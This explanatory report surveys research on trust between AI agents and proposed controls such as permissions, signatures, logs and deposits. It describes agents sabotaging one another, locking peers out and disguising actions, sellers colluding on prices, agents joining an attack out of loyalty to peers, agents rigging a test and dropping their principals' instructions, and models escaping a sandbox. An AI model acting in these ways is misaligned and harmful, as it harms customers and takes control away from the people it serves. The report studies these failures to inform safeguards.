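Anthropic argues that believing a liar and ignoring a lone honest member are both failures to balance scepticism with trust, so "turning a simple dial" to fix one makes the other worse. Suppose that an agent sometimes receives a report that contradicts what everyone else thinks, and that 60% of these reports are true and the rest are lies. The agent believes a share t of them, whoever they come from. It is right when it believes a true report or rejects a lie, so its chance of being right is

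0.6t + 0.4(1 − t) = 0.4 + 0.2t.

The best setting is t = 1, where the agent believes every report, including the lies, and is right 60% of the time. At t = 0, it rejects every report, including the true ones, and is right only 40% of the time. If the agent could examine each report and correctly judge whether it was true 80% of the time, it would do better than it could with any value of t.

Robinson and colleagues' experiments show much the same problem in recent models. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as avoiding a shopping scam or choosing a safe fix for some code. Another model offered advice, with a hidden instruction to be either helpful or malicious. Without any advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. The researchers also tried two ways of making them more careful. One was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The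 other was a program that judged the recommended action separately, without letting the adviser's arguments influence the judgement. The average results were roughly as follows:

| | Success with a malicious adviser | Success with a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Separate judgement | 67% | 74% |

Both measures helped against malicious advisers, but the models also lost some of the help from good ones. With the separate judgement, the models did about as well as they had without an adviser, whether the adviser was good or malicious, so the protection seems to have come largely from listening less to advisers. Robinson and colleagues attribute this partly to the weight they gave the models' own choices, which a developer could adjust.

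Compared with ignoring all advice, unprotected models gained about 20 percentage points from a helpful adviser and lost about 41 from a malicious one. By the earlier threshold, following advice is better on average than ignoring it if more than 41/(41 + 20), or about 67%, of advisers are helpful. This calculation treats every failure as equally bad, but downloading a virus is usually much worse than paying too much for a laptop, so the share would need to be higher for advice about downloads.

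The models could often tell good advice from bad, but didn't use that judgement unless asked. When the researchers asked them to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious recommendations an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Anthropic similarly concluded that its models understood that sources have their own incentives but did not act on this without prompting.

Adding sceptics to a group has mixed results too. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to argue with the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When the observers joined the discussion, groups settled on the liar's answer 90% less often, but also on the right answer less often.

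An agent could do better by making its trust depend on how a peer knows something. In Anthropic's scout test, the liar contradicted other agents about things they had also seen. In the hidden-profile test, nobody else had the decisive facts, so a lack of confirmation was no reason for doubt. An agent that discounted contradicted reports but not unconfirmed ones could do well on both tests. It would also need to count only peers with first-hand knowledge, because five agents repeating one report add no evidence. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, which would be hard to explain if it were simply more trusting or more suspicious than the other models.

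This approach is still vulnerable to a liar who claims to have seen something that nobody else could have seen. People have the same problem, and Anthropic points out that they don't rely on judgement alone to solve it. The risk of a bad reputation discourages lying, and courts discount the testimony of people with something to gain while protecting a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such institutions and, as Anthropic puts it, have "no colleague who remembers them".

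An agent that hears a surprising report can at least wait before deciding whether to believe it. It could ask its peer how it knows and whether anyone else can confirm the report, much as a Wikipedia editor asks a newcomer for a source. An honest peer loses little by answering, while a liar has to invent more details that others may be able to check.

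## Do AI agents cooperate when they should, and only then?

AI agents often fail to cooperate when they should, and sometimes cooperate when they shouldn't. When Anthropic gave copies of one model incompatible instructions, the copies soon mistook one another for saboteurs and retaliated with sabotage. In simulated markets, agents have kept prices high at customers' expense, sometimes by agreement and sometimes without communicating. Assuming good faith could prevent many of the pointless fights, but an agent would still have to judge whether what a peer wants help with is worth doing.

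### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's conflict experiment, published in August 2026, used three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and an instruction to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. They couldn't all succeed, because whenever one agent put its version into service, it displaced another agent's.

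With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They interfered with one another's programs, shut one another out of the machine and disguised some of their own actions as another agent's work. The sabotage became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time, and sorted the outcomes into four kinds. Some runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Others ended by force, when one agent locked the rest out, or by passivity, when all but one gave up. The remaining runs never settled.

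Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each of the two left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They explained their goals, often in notes attached to their code, apologised for the damage, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that "my peers have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the others might be trying to do, which Anthropic thinks is why they kept escalating.

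The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because agents running on the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. A more capable agent can win a fight faster, so it can do more damage before it realises the fight was unnecessary. If real customers depended on the machine, an apology two hours later might not help them much.

Anthropic drew on behaviour it had seen in real use, but it designed the experiment to produce a conflict, so the results don't show how often agents fight in ordinary work. All three agents in a run were also copies of one model, so they were likely to misread the situation in the same way at the same time. A group of different models might include one that asked a question first.

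### Mistaking a conflict of aims for malice

Wikipedia's norm exists to prevent this kind of mistake. Suppose one editor wants an article on a bridge to give its length in metres, and another wants feet. Each finds that somebody keeps changing the number back. If each concludes the other is a vandal, they can spend an evening undoing each other's work, though neither wants to harm the article.

When an agent finds its work replaced, that is little evidence of sabotage, because a colleague with different instructions would also have replaced it. The agents in the experiment nevertheless treated it as strong evidence of malice. An agent that assumed good faith could have restored its version once, left a note saying who had asked for it, and waited for an answer.

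Once one agent retaliates, the others have better evidence of hostility. An agent that finds a peer deliberately disabling its programs is right to think the peer is now working against it, and has reason to protect itself. The agents' suspicion had become self-fulfilling, so by the second hour an agent could have judged its peers' behavior correctly and still been wrong about how the trouble began.

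On Wikipedia, only administrators can block people, but in at least some runs every agent could lock out the agents it was in conflict with. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access and noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against the prospect of an endless fight. The same suspicion would have caused less damage if no agent had been able to lock out another.

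Giving agents a way to talk helps only if they use it to find out what the others want. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler game in which agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. It reports that early attacks were common, even in versions where the agents could send public messages. Some agents used the messages to reassure one another or propose informal rules, while others openly argued for dominance or for striking first. Many seem to have responded to uncertainty by attacking without waiting to learn whether the others were dangerous.

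### What agents gain by working together

In another test, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had the same instructions and a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent then decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

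With Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The forum group also processed far more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), 27 million compared with 6.5 million. It found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.2.

Most of that difference comes from where the agents searched. The independent agents could search only each project's core code, while the forum group could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token when only the core code is counted. The test is therefore good evidence that agents on a forum can choose useful places to search, but poor evidence that cooperation makes the same search more efficient.

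Even so, the two methods complemented each other, since the forum group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Agents on the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The model mattered too, as a forum group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

This kind of cooperation requires little trust. An agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's work, and a false report still had to get past the reviewers. Cooperation is much harder when the pieces have to fit together. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

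Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely by avoiding one another, since a typical agent worked almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. All the games were bad, even those made by the agents that coordinated best.

Two agents can do worse than one. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time when each had to add a feature to the same program. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026) tested agents on tasks that contradicted each other. With openly available models, one agent that could see both tasks satisfied them 96% of the time, while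 agents working in parallel did so 32% of the time, even though they could check their work against the correct tests.

Giving each agent a second turn cost nearly twice as much as using the single agent, and it did not make joint success more likely than one hand-over did.

These coding agents had no reason to harm one another, so assuming good faith would not have been enough. They needed to know what their peers were doing. *AgentRoom* (2026) found that agents sharing a workspace benefited from claiming files, announcing their progress and checking what others had claimed. Without this, several agents working at once did worse than one agent alone. Software that merged their edits automatically kept their text identical but did not give them a shared plan. Wikipedia editors also need to know what others are doing, which is why an unexplained deletion causes more trouble than one with a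 short comment.

### How models play repeated games

Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma show more exactly how willing different models are to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on this game and 37 others. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the earlier example of two agents swapping data. Matches lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this from the start.

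| Model | Cooperation overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma once, so some models are much more cooperative than people and others much less. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and then played close to tit for tat, copying its opponent's previous move. Gemini 3 Pro did much the same until the last round, when nobody could retaliate, and then always defected. After nine rounds, an opponent would have had a good opinion of Gemini 3 Pro, even though it was about to defect in the tenth.

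Cooperation can also change sharply between models from the same company. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgraded its purchasing agent could find that the new model treated long-standing suppliers quite differently.

The low rates of forgiveness could cause trouble between well-meaning agents. Suppose two players both follow Opus 4.6's rates for a long time, and let x be the share of moves on which each cooperates. Then

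x = 0.928x + 0.045(1 − x),

which gives x ≈ 0.38. They start out cooperating, but each occasional defection sets off more, and eventually they defect most of the time. If they forgave one defection in three, as in generous tit for tat, x would be about 0.82.

This calculation probably makes the model look less forgiving than it is, because Affonso averaged the rates over all opponents, including some that always defected, and it makes sense not to forgive those. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies and had one trial of each pairing, while the 16 others also played against each other. The mix of opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, however, because that model hardly ever cooperated even with players who had just cooperated.

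*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports more favourable results. In a tournament against 240 established strategies, language models did about as well as the best of them, and sometimes better. They didn't defect first, they retaliated when provoked, and they were generous. When an opponent changed strategy mid-game, they detected the change within a few rounds. In both studies, many models could play a sensible conditional strategy, but it matters a great deal which model an agent meets.

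Copies of the same model don't always cooperate, even though each can expect the others to think as it does. In one of Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy, but it led them to defect at the same moment, and they all scored badly. Agents sharing a job queue each found the same reasonable way to get ahead of the others, and together they flooded the queue, making 2.4 million requests in one run and getting only 117 jobs accepted.

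Rivalry with outsiders can make cooperation easier to sustain. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested three small models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that two of them, Qwen3 and Phi-4, needed competition between groups as well as repeated meetings to keep cooperating. This may be useful within a team, but it is less reassuring for outsiders who have to deal with it.

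### When cooperation means higher prices

In a prisoner's dilemma, people usually hope for mutual cooperation. Competing sellers can face almost the same choice, but when they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a market with four sellers, where the price would be 1.33 under normal competition. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller who cuts the price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08.

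Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market of this kind and told each to make as much profit as it could. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public list.

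*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) similarly found that sellers running on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could send messages. But when they colluded more, they often made less profit overall.

Agents can reach high prices without any suggestion that they should. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions asked each agent to maximise long-term profit and did not say that its competitor was also a machine. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the same happened with GPT-5.2 in a later version of the study.

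Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues also went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about a price war was one cause of the high prices.

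Real competitors may use models from different companies, so Lee tested the cheapest models from four providers, first separately and then in combination. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the agents could not communicate. The table shows profit on a scale from 0%, what sellers would make under competition, to 100%, what a monopoly would make.

| Four sellers running on | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
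|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Claude and Gemini, two each | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each model | 2% | 1.41 |

Customers in the Claude markets paid about 44% more than they would have under competition. The GPT model, GPT-5 Nano, almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, but this did not protect customers in its markets. Its sellers made less profit than competitors normally would, mainly because they usually set prices so high that customers stopped buying.

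Mixing the models sometimes raised prices and sometimes lowered them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that other differences between sellers reduced collusion more reliably. Two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. With three patient agents it rose to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

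The evidence on whether agents obey an instruction not to collude is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. An experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee describes, found that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, while external enforcement did. Pressure for profit can strengthen collusion. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly adjusted agents' instructions to increase profits. The agents' collusion became more stable and carried over to markets they had not seen, though nobody had asked them to collude.

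### Are the sellers really cooperating?

High prices alone don't prove that sellers are cooperating. Economists usually expect a cartel to last only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for such punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a market in the middle of a run, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing what its rival did in the copy and the original.

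Only one of the nine pricing agents running on ready-made models punished the price cut. Most of the others that reached high prices seemed to follow a fixed rule, such as staying near a familiar number, whatever their rivals did. Many agents wrote about price wars but never started one. Fish and colleagues had found that their agents lowered their prices when a rival did, which looks like punishment. But Tran and Yu point out that a seller who thinks only of today's profit would also match part of the cut.

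Lee's results fit this explanation fairly well. After the first 30 rounds, Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 18% of the time, and Gemini sellers 22%. Yet the Claude sellers mentioned cooperating or coordinating in 46% of their notes, and the Gemini sellers in 53%.

Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedies may differ. Closing the agents' private channel might help if they have agreed on a price, but it wouldn't stop them from pricing high out of habit, which requires no trust between sellers. The agreements in Anthropic's experiment are therefore stronger evidence of unwanted cooperation than the high prices that agents reached without communicating.

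### Loyalty to a project and loyalty to peers

A Wikipedia editor can presume that a stranger means to help the encyclopedia without having to help with whatever the stranger wants. Two editors who promise to defend each other's articles regardless of the sources may trust each other completely, but they put each other ahead of the encyclopedia and make it worse. Assuming good faith works because editors are presumed to share a purpose, and others can check their edits against it.

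Agents that treat one another as trustworthy may have no such purpose in common. The sellers in the pricing experiments were rivals, and the only thing they could usefully cooperate on was charging customers more. That might have pleased their owners, but it could also have drawn the attention of a competition authority. On DseWiki, agents used someone else's site to help one another while its moderator tried to clean up.

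Agents can also side with their peers against the people they are supposed to serve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 90% of the agents active on a shared message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face joined in despite realising it was wrong, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

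A milder version of the problem appeared in Anthropic's conflict experiment. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute with a contest to see which language made the program run best. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result gracefully and abandoned their instructions. This was far better than sabotage, and somebody had to give way, but the people who had given the instructions should have decided which language to use.

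Anthropic counts as a truce any resolution that all the agents accepted, whether they asked a human to choose or made the choice among themselves. The 98% figure therefore measures how well Mythos 5 agents got along with one another, not how faithfully they served their principals. Asking a human takes longer, and the human may be unavailable, but it more closely resembles what Wikipedians do when they take a disagreement to a discussion page, where people outside the dispute can see it and object.

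Making agents more cooperative in general might have prevented the fight over the program, but it could also make price agreements easier to reach. Even an agent that assumes a peer is acting in good faith has to consider whom their cooperation would help and whom it would harm. A seller's agent that receives a proposal for a minimum price should refuse, even if it believes that the sender is honest and will keep its word.

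## Which rules and checks are proposed for trust between AI agents?

Most proposals would have an AI agent be polite to unfamiliar agents but give them very little power. Anthropic asks its Claude models to be courteous to other agents without taking their orders, and OpenAI's models should not treat text from outside sources as instructions unless someone with authority has told them to. Security specialists recommend checking every request, whoever makes it. An agent can follow all this advice and still assume good faith, because the advice mostly restricts what unfamiliar agents can get it to do, rather than what it believes about their intentions.

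### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how Claude should behave. The document sorts everyone Claude deals with by role. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. An agent that negotiates with Claude for someone else is not a principal, even if it is another copy of Claude.

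Claude should be courteous to such agents as long as they show basic courtesy too. It doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it may treat them with suspicion once it "becomes clear" that they are adversarial or mean harm. This resembles the rebuttable presumption in Wikipedia's guideline, but is weaker in that Wikipedia's editors should stay civil even towards people who are obviously acting in bad faith. An agent may be rude only because somebody wrote its instructions badly, so rudeness alone is poor evidence of bad intentions.

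Anthropic's rule is that Claude should treat instructions from another agent or in a document as information. If a peer writes "send me the file", Claude still has to decide whether its own principals would want it to send the file. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one agent took the word "GO" from another as authorisation to run code. An agent following Anthropic's rule would have noted that its peer wanted it to proceed, then looked for permission from somebody entitled to give it.

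When one copy of Claude assigns work to others, it acts as their operator or user, but what they send back has no authority over it. An order that a subagent finds on a web page and passes to the coordinating agent therefore doesn't become a valid instruction. The rule protects subagents less, because an attacker who takes control of the coordinating agent can give them orders they would normally follow, unless they notice that the orders are harmful. Askell and colleagues do ask Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt when an instruction could do more damage.

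Claude should also be warier of unverified messages that loosen its restrictions than of those that tighten them. It can reasonably stop and check if a stranger warns that a command will delete customer records, but it shouldn't run the command just because a stranger says somebody approved it. This makes sense when waiting is harmless, although an attacker could send false warnings to delay urgent work.

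Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always behave as the constitution describes. Askell and colleagues expect to write more detailed guidance for settings with several agents, where it may be hard to tell who has which role.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI reaches a similar rule by ranking instructions. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, puts the company's fixed rules first, then its other instructions, then the developer's, and then the user's. Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default. A message from another company's agent would normally reach a model in one of these forms, so the model should read it as information.

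This protection depends on how the developer connects the agents. The application labels each message with a role, and the model cannot change the label. If a developer's software passes on a stranger's messages as though a user had typed them, the stranger gets a user's authority, even if the model behaves as OpenAI intends.

Users can also delegate authority without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature probably wants it to follow the instructions in the project's own files. OpenAI asks its models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Suppose a user tells the model to follow a page of security updates on a company's internal wiki, and the page includes an instruction to turn off two-factor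 authentication. The model should check with the user first.

The 2025 *Model Spec* includes a similar principle, "Assume best intentions", but it concerns the people the model works for. A user who types "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of when company insiders may lawfully trade shares, not a lecture about crime. When the model deals with an outside party, it should assess whether that party is trustworthy and be careful if it requests information that the task doesn't require. This difference is justified because a user is entitled to take many risks with their own money and data, while an outside agent that requests either is asking the model to take those risks on the user's behalf.

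OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. Messages from unfamiliar agents will produce many difficult cases, since a reasonable request and the first step of a fraud can use the same words.

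### Zero trust

Zero trust is a principle of computer security under which no one gets access just because they are inside a network or have behaved well so far. In an older kind of network, a computer that got past the outer defences could often reach most of what was inside. A zero-trust system checks who is making each request and whether they are allowed to make it, and gives them only the permissions they need.

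TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives similar advice for AI agents. Developers should give agents only the tools and access their tasks require, and a human should approve payments, data exports, access changes and anything destructive. The application's code should check every action against what the user is allowed to do, because a persuasive message can change what a model tries to do but not what the code permits. The code can also have flaws, however, and OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment in July 2026.

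Zero trust implies little about anyone's motives. A bank clerk who asks a regular customer for identification isn't accusing the customer of fraud. Wikipedia already separates trust in an editor's motives from permissions, since even an editor whom everyone respects can't delete a page without an administrator's powers. Editors assume good faith when they interpret one another's conduct, and permissions limit the damage if they are wrong. An agent with tight permissions can therefore interpret other agents' conduct more generously.

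The two principles do conflict, because every check takes time and some honest agents will lack the credentials to pass it. A small charity's agent might have no certificate because nobody at the charity knew it needed one. If every site turned such agents away, they could never show that they were acting in good faith.

Zero trust can also conflict with assuming good faith if a developer writes it into an agent's instructions instead of its software. An agent told to trust nobody may doubt its peers' motives as well as restrict their access. In Anthropic's conflict experiment, copies of Claude concluded that their peers were saboteurs even without being told to distrust them. It would be safer to have the software block dangerous actions and to instruct the agent to ask a peer what it is trying to do.

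Access checks also can't determine whether a message is true. A scout with a valid identity and permission to report on traffic can still lie about it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, divided the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Zero trust can limit a conflict by preventing agents from locking one another out, but it does much less to stop two well-meaning agents from misunderstanding each other or two authorised sellers from agreeing on a high price.

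Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement instead of giving it strict rules. But Askell and colleagues think rules make more sense where mistakes would be very harmful, where judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. All of these conditions apply when a stranger asks an agent for money. The agent can use its judgement when a stranger's message is merely confusing, and ask what it means, because few of the conditions apply.

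### A framework for agents from different organisations

How much checking an agent needs also depends on whether anybody can enforce rules on both sides. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (August 2026) for the Australian government. Their framework distinguishes three settings.

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust |
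|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | The agents come from the same organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations accept shared rules | The shared rules and whoever administers them |
| Open | Nobody governs all of them | Verification, or there is no trust |

The least governed connection determines the setting. For example, a shop may build a customer service agent for people and assume that it controls every agent involved. When a customer sends an agent to ask about a refund, the shop is dealing with an agent it doesn't control and may know nothing about. Its existing precautions may no longer be enough, even though its software hasn't changed.

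In open settings, Reid and colleagues recommend distrust as the default, with every interaction contained and verified. This advice mainly concerns what an agent should rely on, rather than whether it should assume good faith. An organisation can restrict its agent to a few safe actions, or help build voluntary standards and public systems that let strangers verify one another. Neither measure requires the agent to presume that a stranger is malicious.

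Agents in a single organisation need checks too, because they tend to assume that a colleague's request has already been approved. This can produce a "confused deputy", an agent that is tricked into using its access on behalf of an agent without that access. Suppose a scheduling agent cannot open salary records, but asks a payroll agent for them "to plan a meeting". If the software checks only whether the payroll agent may read the records, the request succeeds. The software should check whether the person behind the original request may see them.

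Many failures happen without bad intentions. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form with a field for the departure airport, the empty field would have prompted the booking agent to ask. Neither agent deceived the other, and checking their identities wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

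The framework is more useful for finding gaps than for showing which precautions work. Reid and colleagues based it on published research and consultations with companies, and they leave each organisation to choose controls according to what it could lose. In mid-2026 they found that companies rarely designed systems in which agents coordinated, so few organisations can have much experience of coordinating their agents with unfamiliar ones.

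### Proving who is responsible for an agent

Reid and colleagues argue that somebody identifiable should be answerable for every agent, because dismissal and legal liability can't deter the agent itself. Digital signatures are one way to arrange this. An authority checks a company's legal identity and issues a certificate for its agent. The agent signs each message with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the agent sent the message and nobody altered it. The certificate can also state what the company has authorised the agent to do and when that permission ends.

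Signatures would have helped the moderator of DseWiki, who had no obvious company to contact. If every agent had had to identify its owner, the site could have set one edit limit for the whole fleet. In Anthropic's conflict experiment, agents disguised some of their actions as another agent's work. Requiring a signature on each action would have prevented this, as long as no agent could reach another's keys.

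A version of this already exists inside ChatGPT. Eligible American online businesses have been able to publish agents there that answer customers' questions since November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Somebody from the business must first claim it and pass an identity check. This gives customers a company to complain to, but only because OpenAI controls the place where they meet the agent, and nobody has similar control over the open web.

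A valid signature doesn't show that a request is honest. An attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to make it sign anything, and a fraudster can register a real company with no assets. Sites that require identification will also exclude people with good reasons for privacy, unless an intermediary can confirm that an accountable owner exists without revealing who it is. Operators who intend to break the rules won't sign, so sites still have to decide how to treat unsigned agents. A fairly mild option would be to let them read public pages but not edit.

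### Keeping a record of past conduct

A reputation system lets agents learn from one another's experience. After each deal, both sides sign a rating, which the system attaches to the agent's owner and version. A seller that takes payment without delivering would soon have fewer buyers. But a reputation lasts only as long as the identity it is attached to, so these systems remain vulnerable to easily created pseudonyms and Sybil attacks.

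Even a genuine record of honest deals may be weak evidence that an agent can be trusted. Suppose a bad deal would lose 5,000 and a good one would gain 10. Dealing with an agent is then worthwhile only if it is honest in more than about 499 deals out of 500. An agent that cheats at random in one deal out of 500 still has about a 37% chance of completing 500 deals without cheating. That chance falls to 5% only after about 1,500 deals, and most agents will never have a record that long.

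Past deals must also be comparable to the new one. An agent could sell 1,500 reports at 5 each, deliver them all, and then disappear with a payment of 5,000. A system can make this harder by showing the value and type of past deals along with their number, so that a buyer would see the seller had never handled a deal worth more than 5.

### Expanding permissions in stages

A stranger can first be allowed only to suggest changes, then to make small ones, and later to make larger ones. Wikipedia's rules for new accounts work like this, but limits based only on time and activity did not stop the Orangemoody accounts.

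It is better to limit what somebody can do alone at every stage, including the last. On XZ Utils, a rule that two maintainers must approve every release would still have applied after Jia Tan became a maintainer. The second maintainer might have missed the backdoor, but Tan would have had to deceive them before releasing it.

Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, the model and user agree on a scope for the model's work, which can list the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest finishing time. Any agents the model delegates work to must keep to the same scope and stop when the model is told to stop. In one example, the model proposes to book a business trip to London within 24 hours for up to $4,000. If a hotel's agent then offered an excellent room for $6,000, the model could treat the offer as information, but the limit would still be $4,000.

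Limits on individual actions can miss harm that builds up gradually. Several students' agents pieced together a professor's whole week by each asking about a different day, and every answer would have complied with a rule that allowed discussing a single day. The professor's agent needed a limit on the total it disclosed to everyone. Limits can also be too tight. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything, and human approval then protects them very little.

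### Undoing actions and keeping logs

Wikipedia's best defence is that edits can be undone, and agents can likewise choose actions that they can undo. A model asked to clean up an inbox can archive old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI also recommends making a backup or doing a trial run before any irreversible action. In the fight over the Python program, automatic backups would have let a human restore any version in minutes, whoever started it.

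A log then shows people what to undo. Reid and colleagues suggest recording what an agent inferred from each message as well as what it received. In the Sydney example, the messages alone would show an accurate request followed by a strange booking, and the recorded inferences would explain the booking by showing that the booking agent had assumed the traveller was an executive. The surrounding software should keep the log, since an agent that writes its own log could leave out anything it wants to hide.

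When agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only half of the record and have reasons not to share it. Agents can also act much faster than people can read, so people may not read even a complete log until something has gone wrong. Backups and logs cannot undo the copying of a customer file.

### Scoring each message

A developer could also have a separate program score every incoming message before the agent acts on it. The score might fall if the sender has no signature, contradicts agents with first-hand knowledge, or requests something unrelated to the task. This would probably have helped the agents that shared individual salaries when somebody needed only a total. It would have done little for the professor, because the program scores each message separately.

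Most warnings will be false when malicious messages are rare, as with detectors for AI-written text. If 100 messages in 100,000 are malicious, a program that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 95 malicious messages and 1,998 innocent ones. Blocking every flagged sender would be a mistake, but asking each one a question would be reasonable.

An agent may also mistake a high score for permission. A verified sender can write a message that contains no lies and still request something it has no right to. The program should report how believable a message is and leave authorization to the access checks.

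### Deposits and liability

The remaining approach is to make cheating expensive. Each side could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if the other proves a breach. Let G be the gain from cheating, d the chance that the victim can prove it, and D the deposit. Cheating does not pay if

dD ≥ G.

If cheating gains 100 and victims can prove it half the time, the deposit must be at least 200, or at least 1,000 if they can prove it only one time in ten. An honest agent gets its deposit back, so it loses only the use of the money. At 5% annual interest, tying up 200 for a week costs about 0.19.

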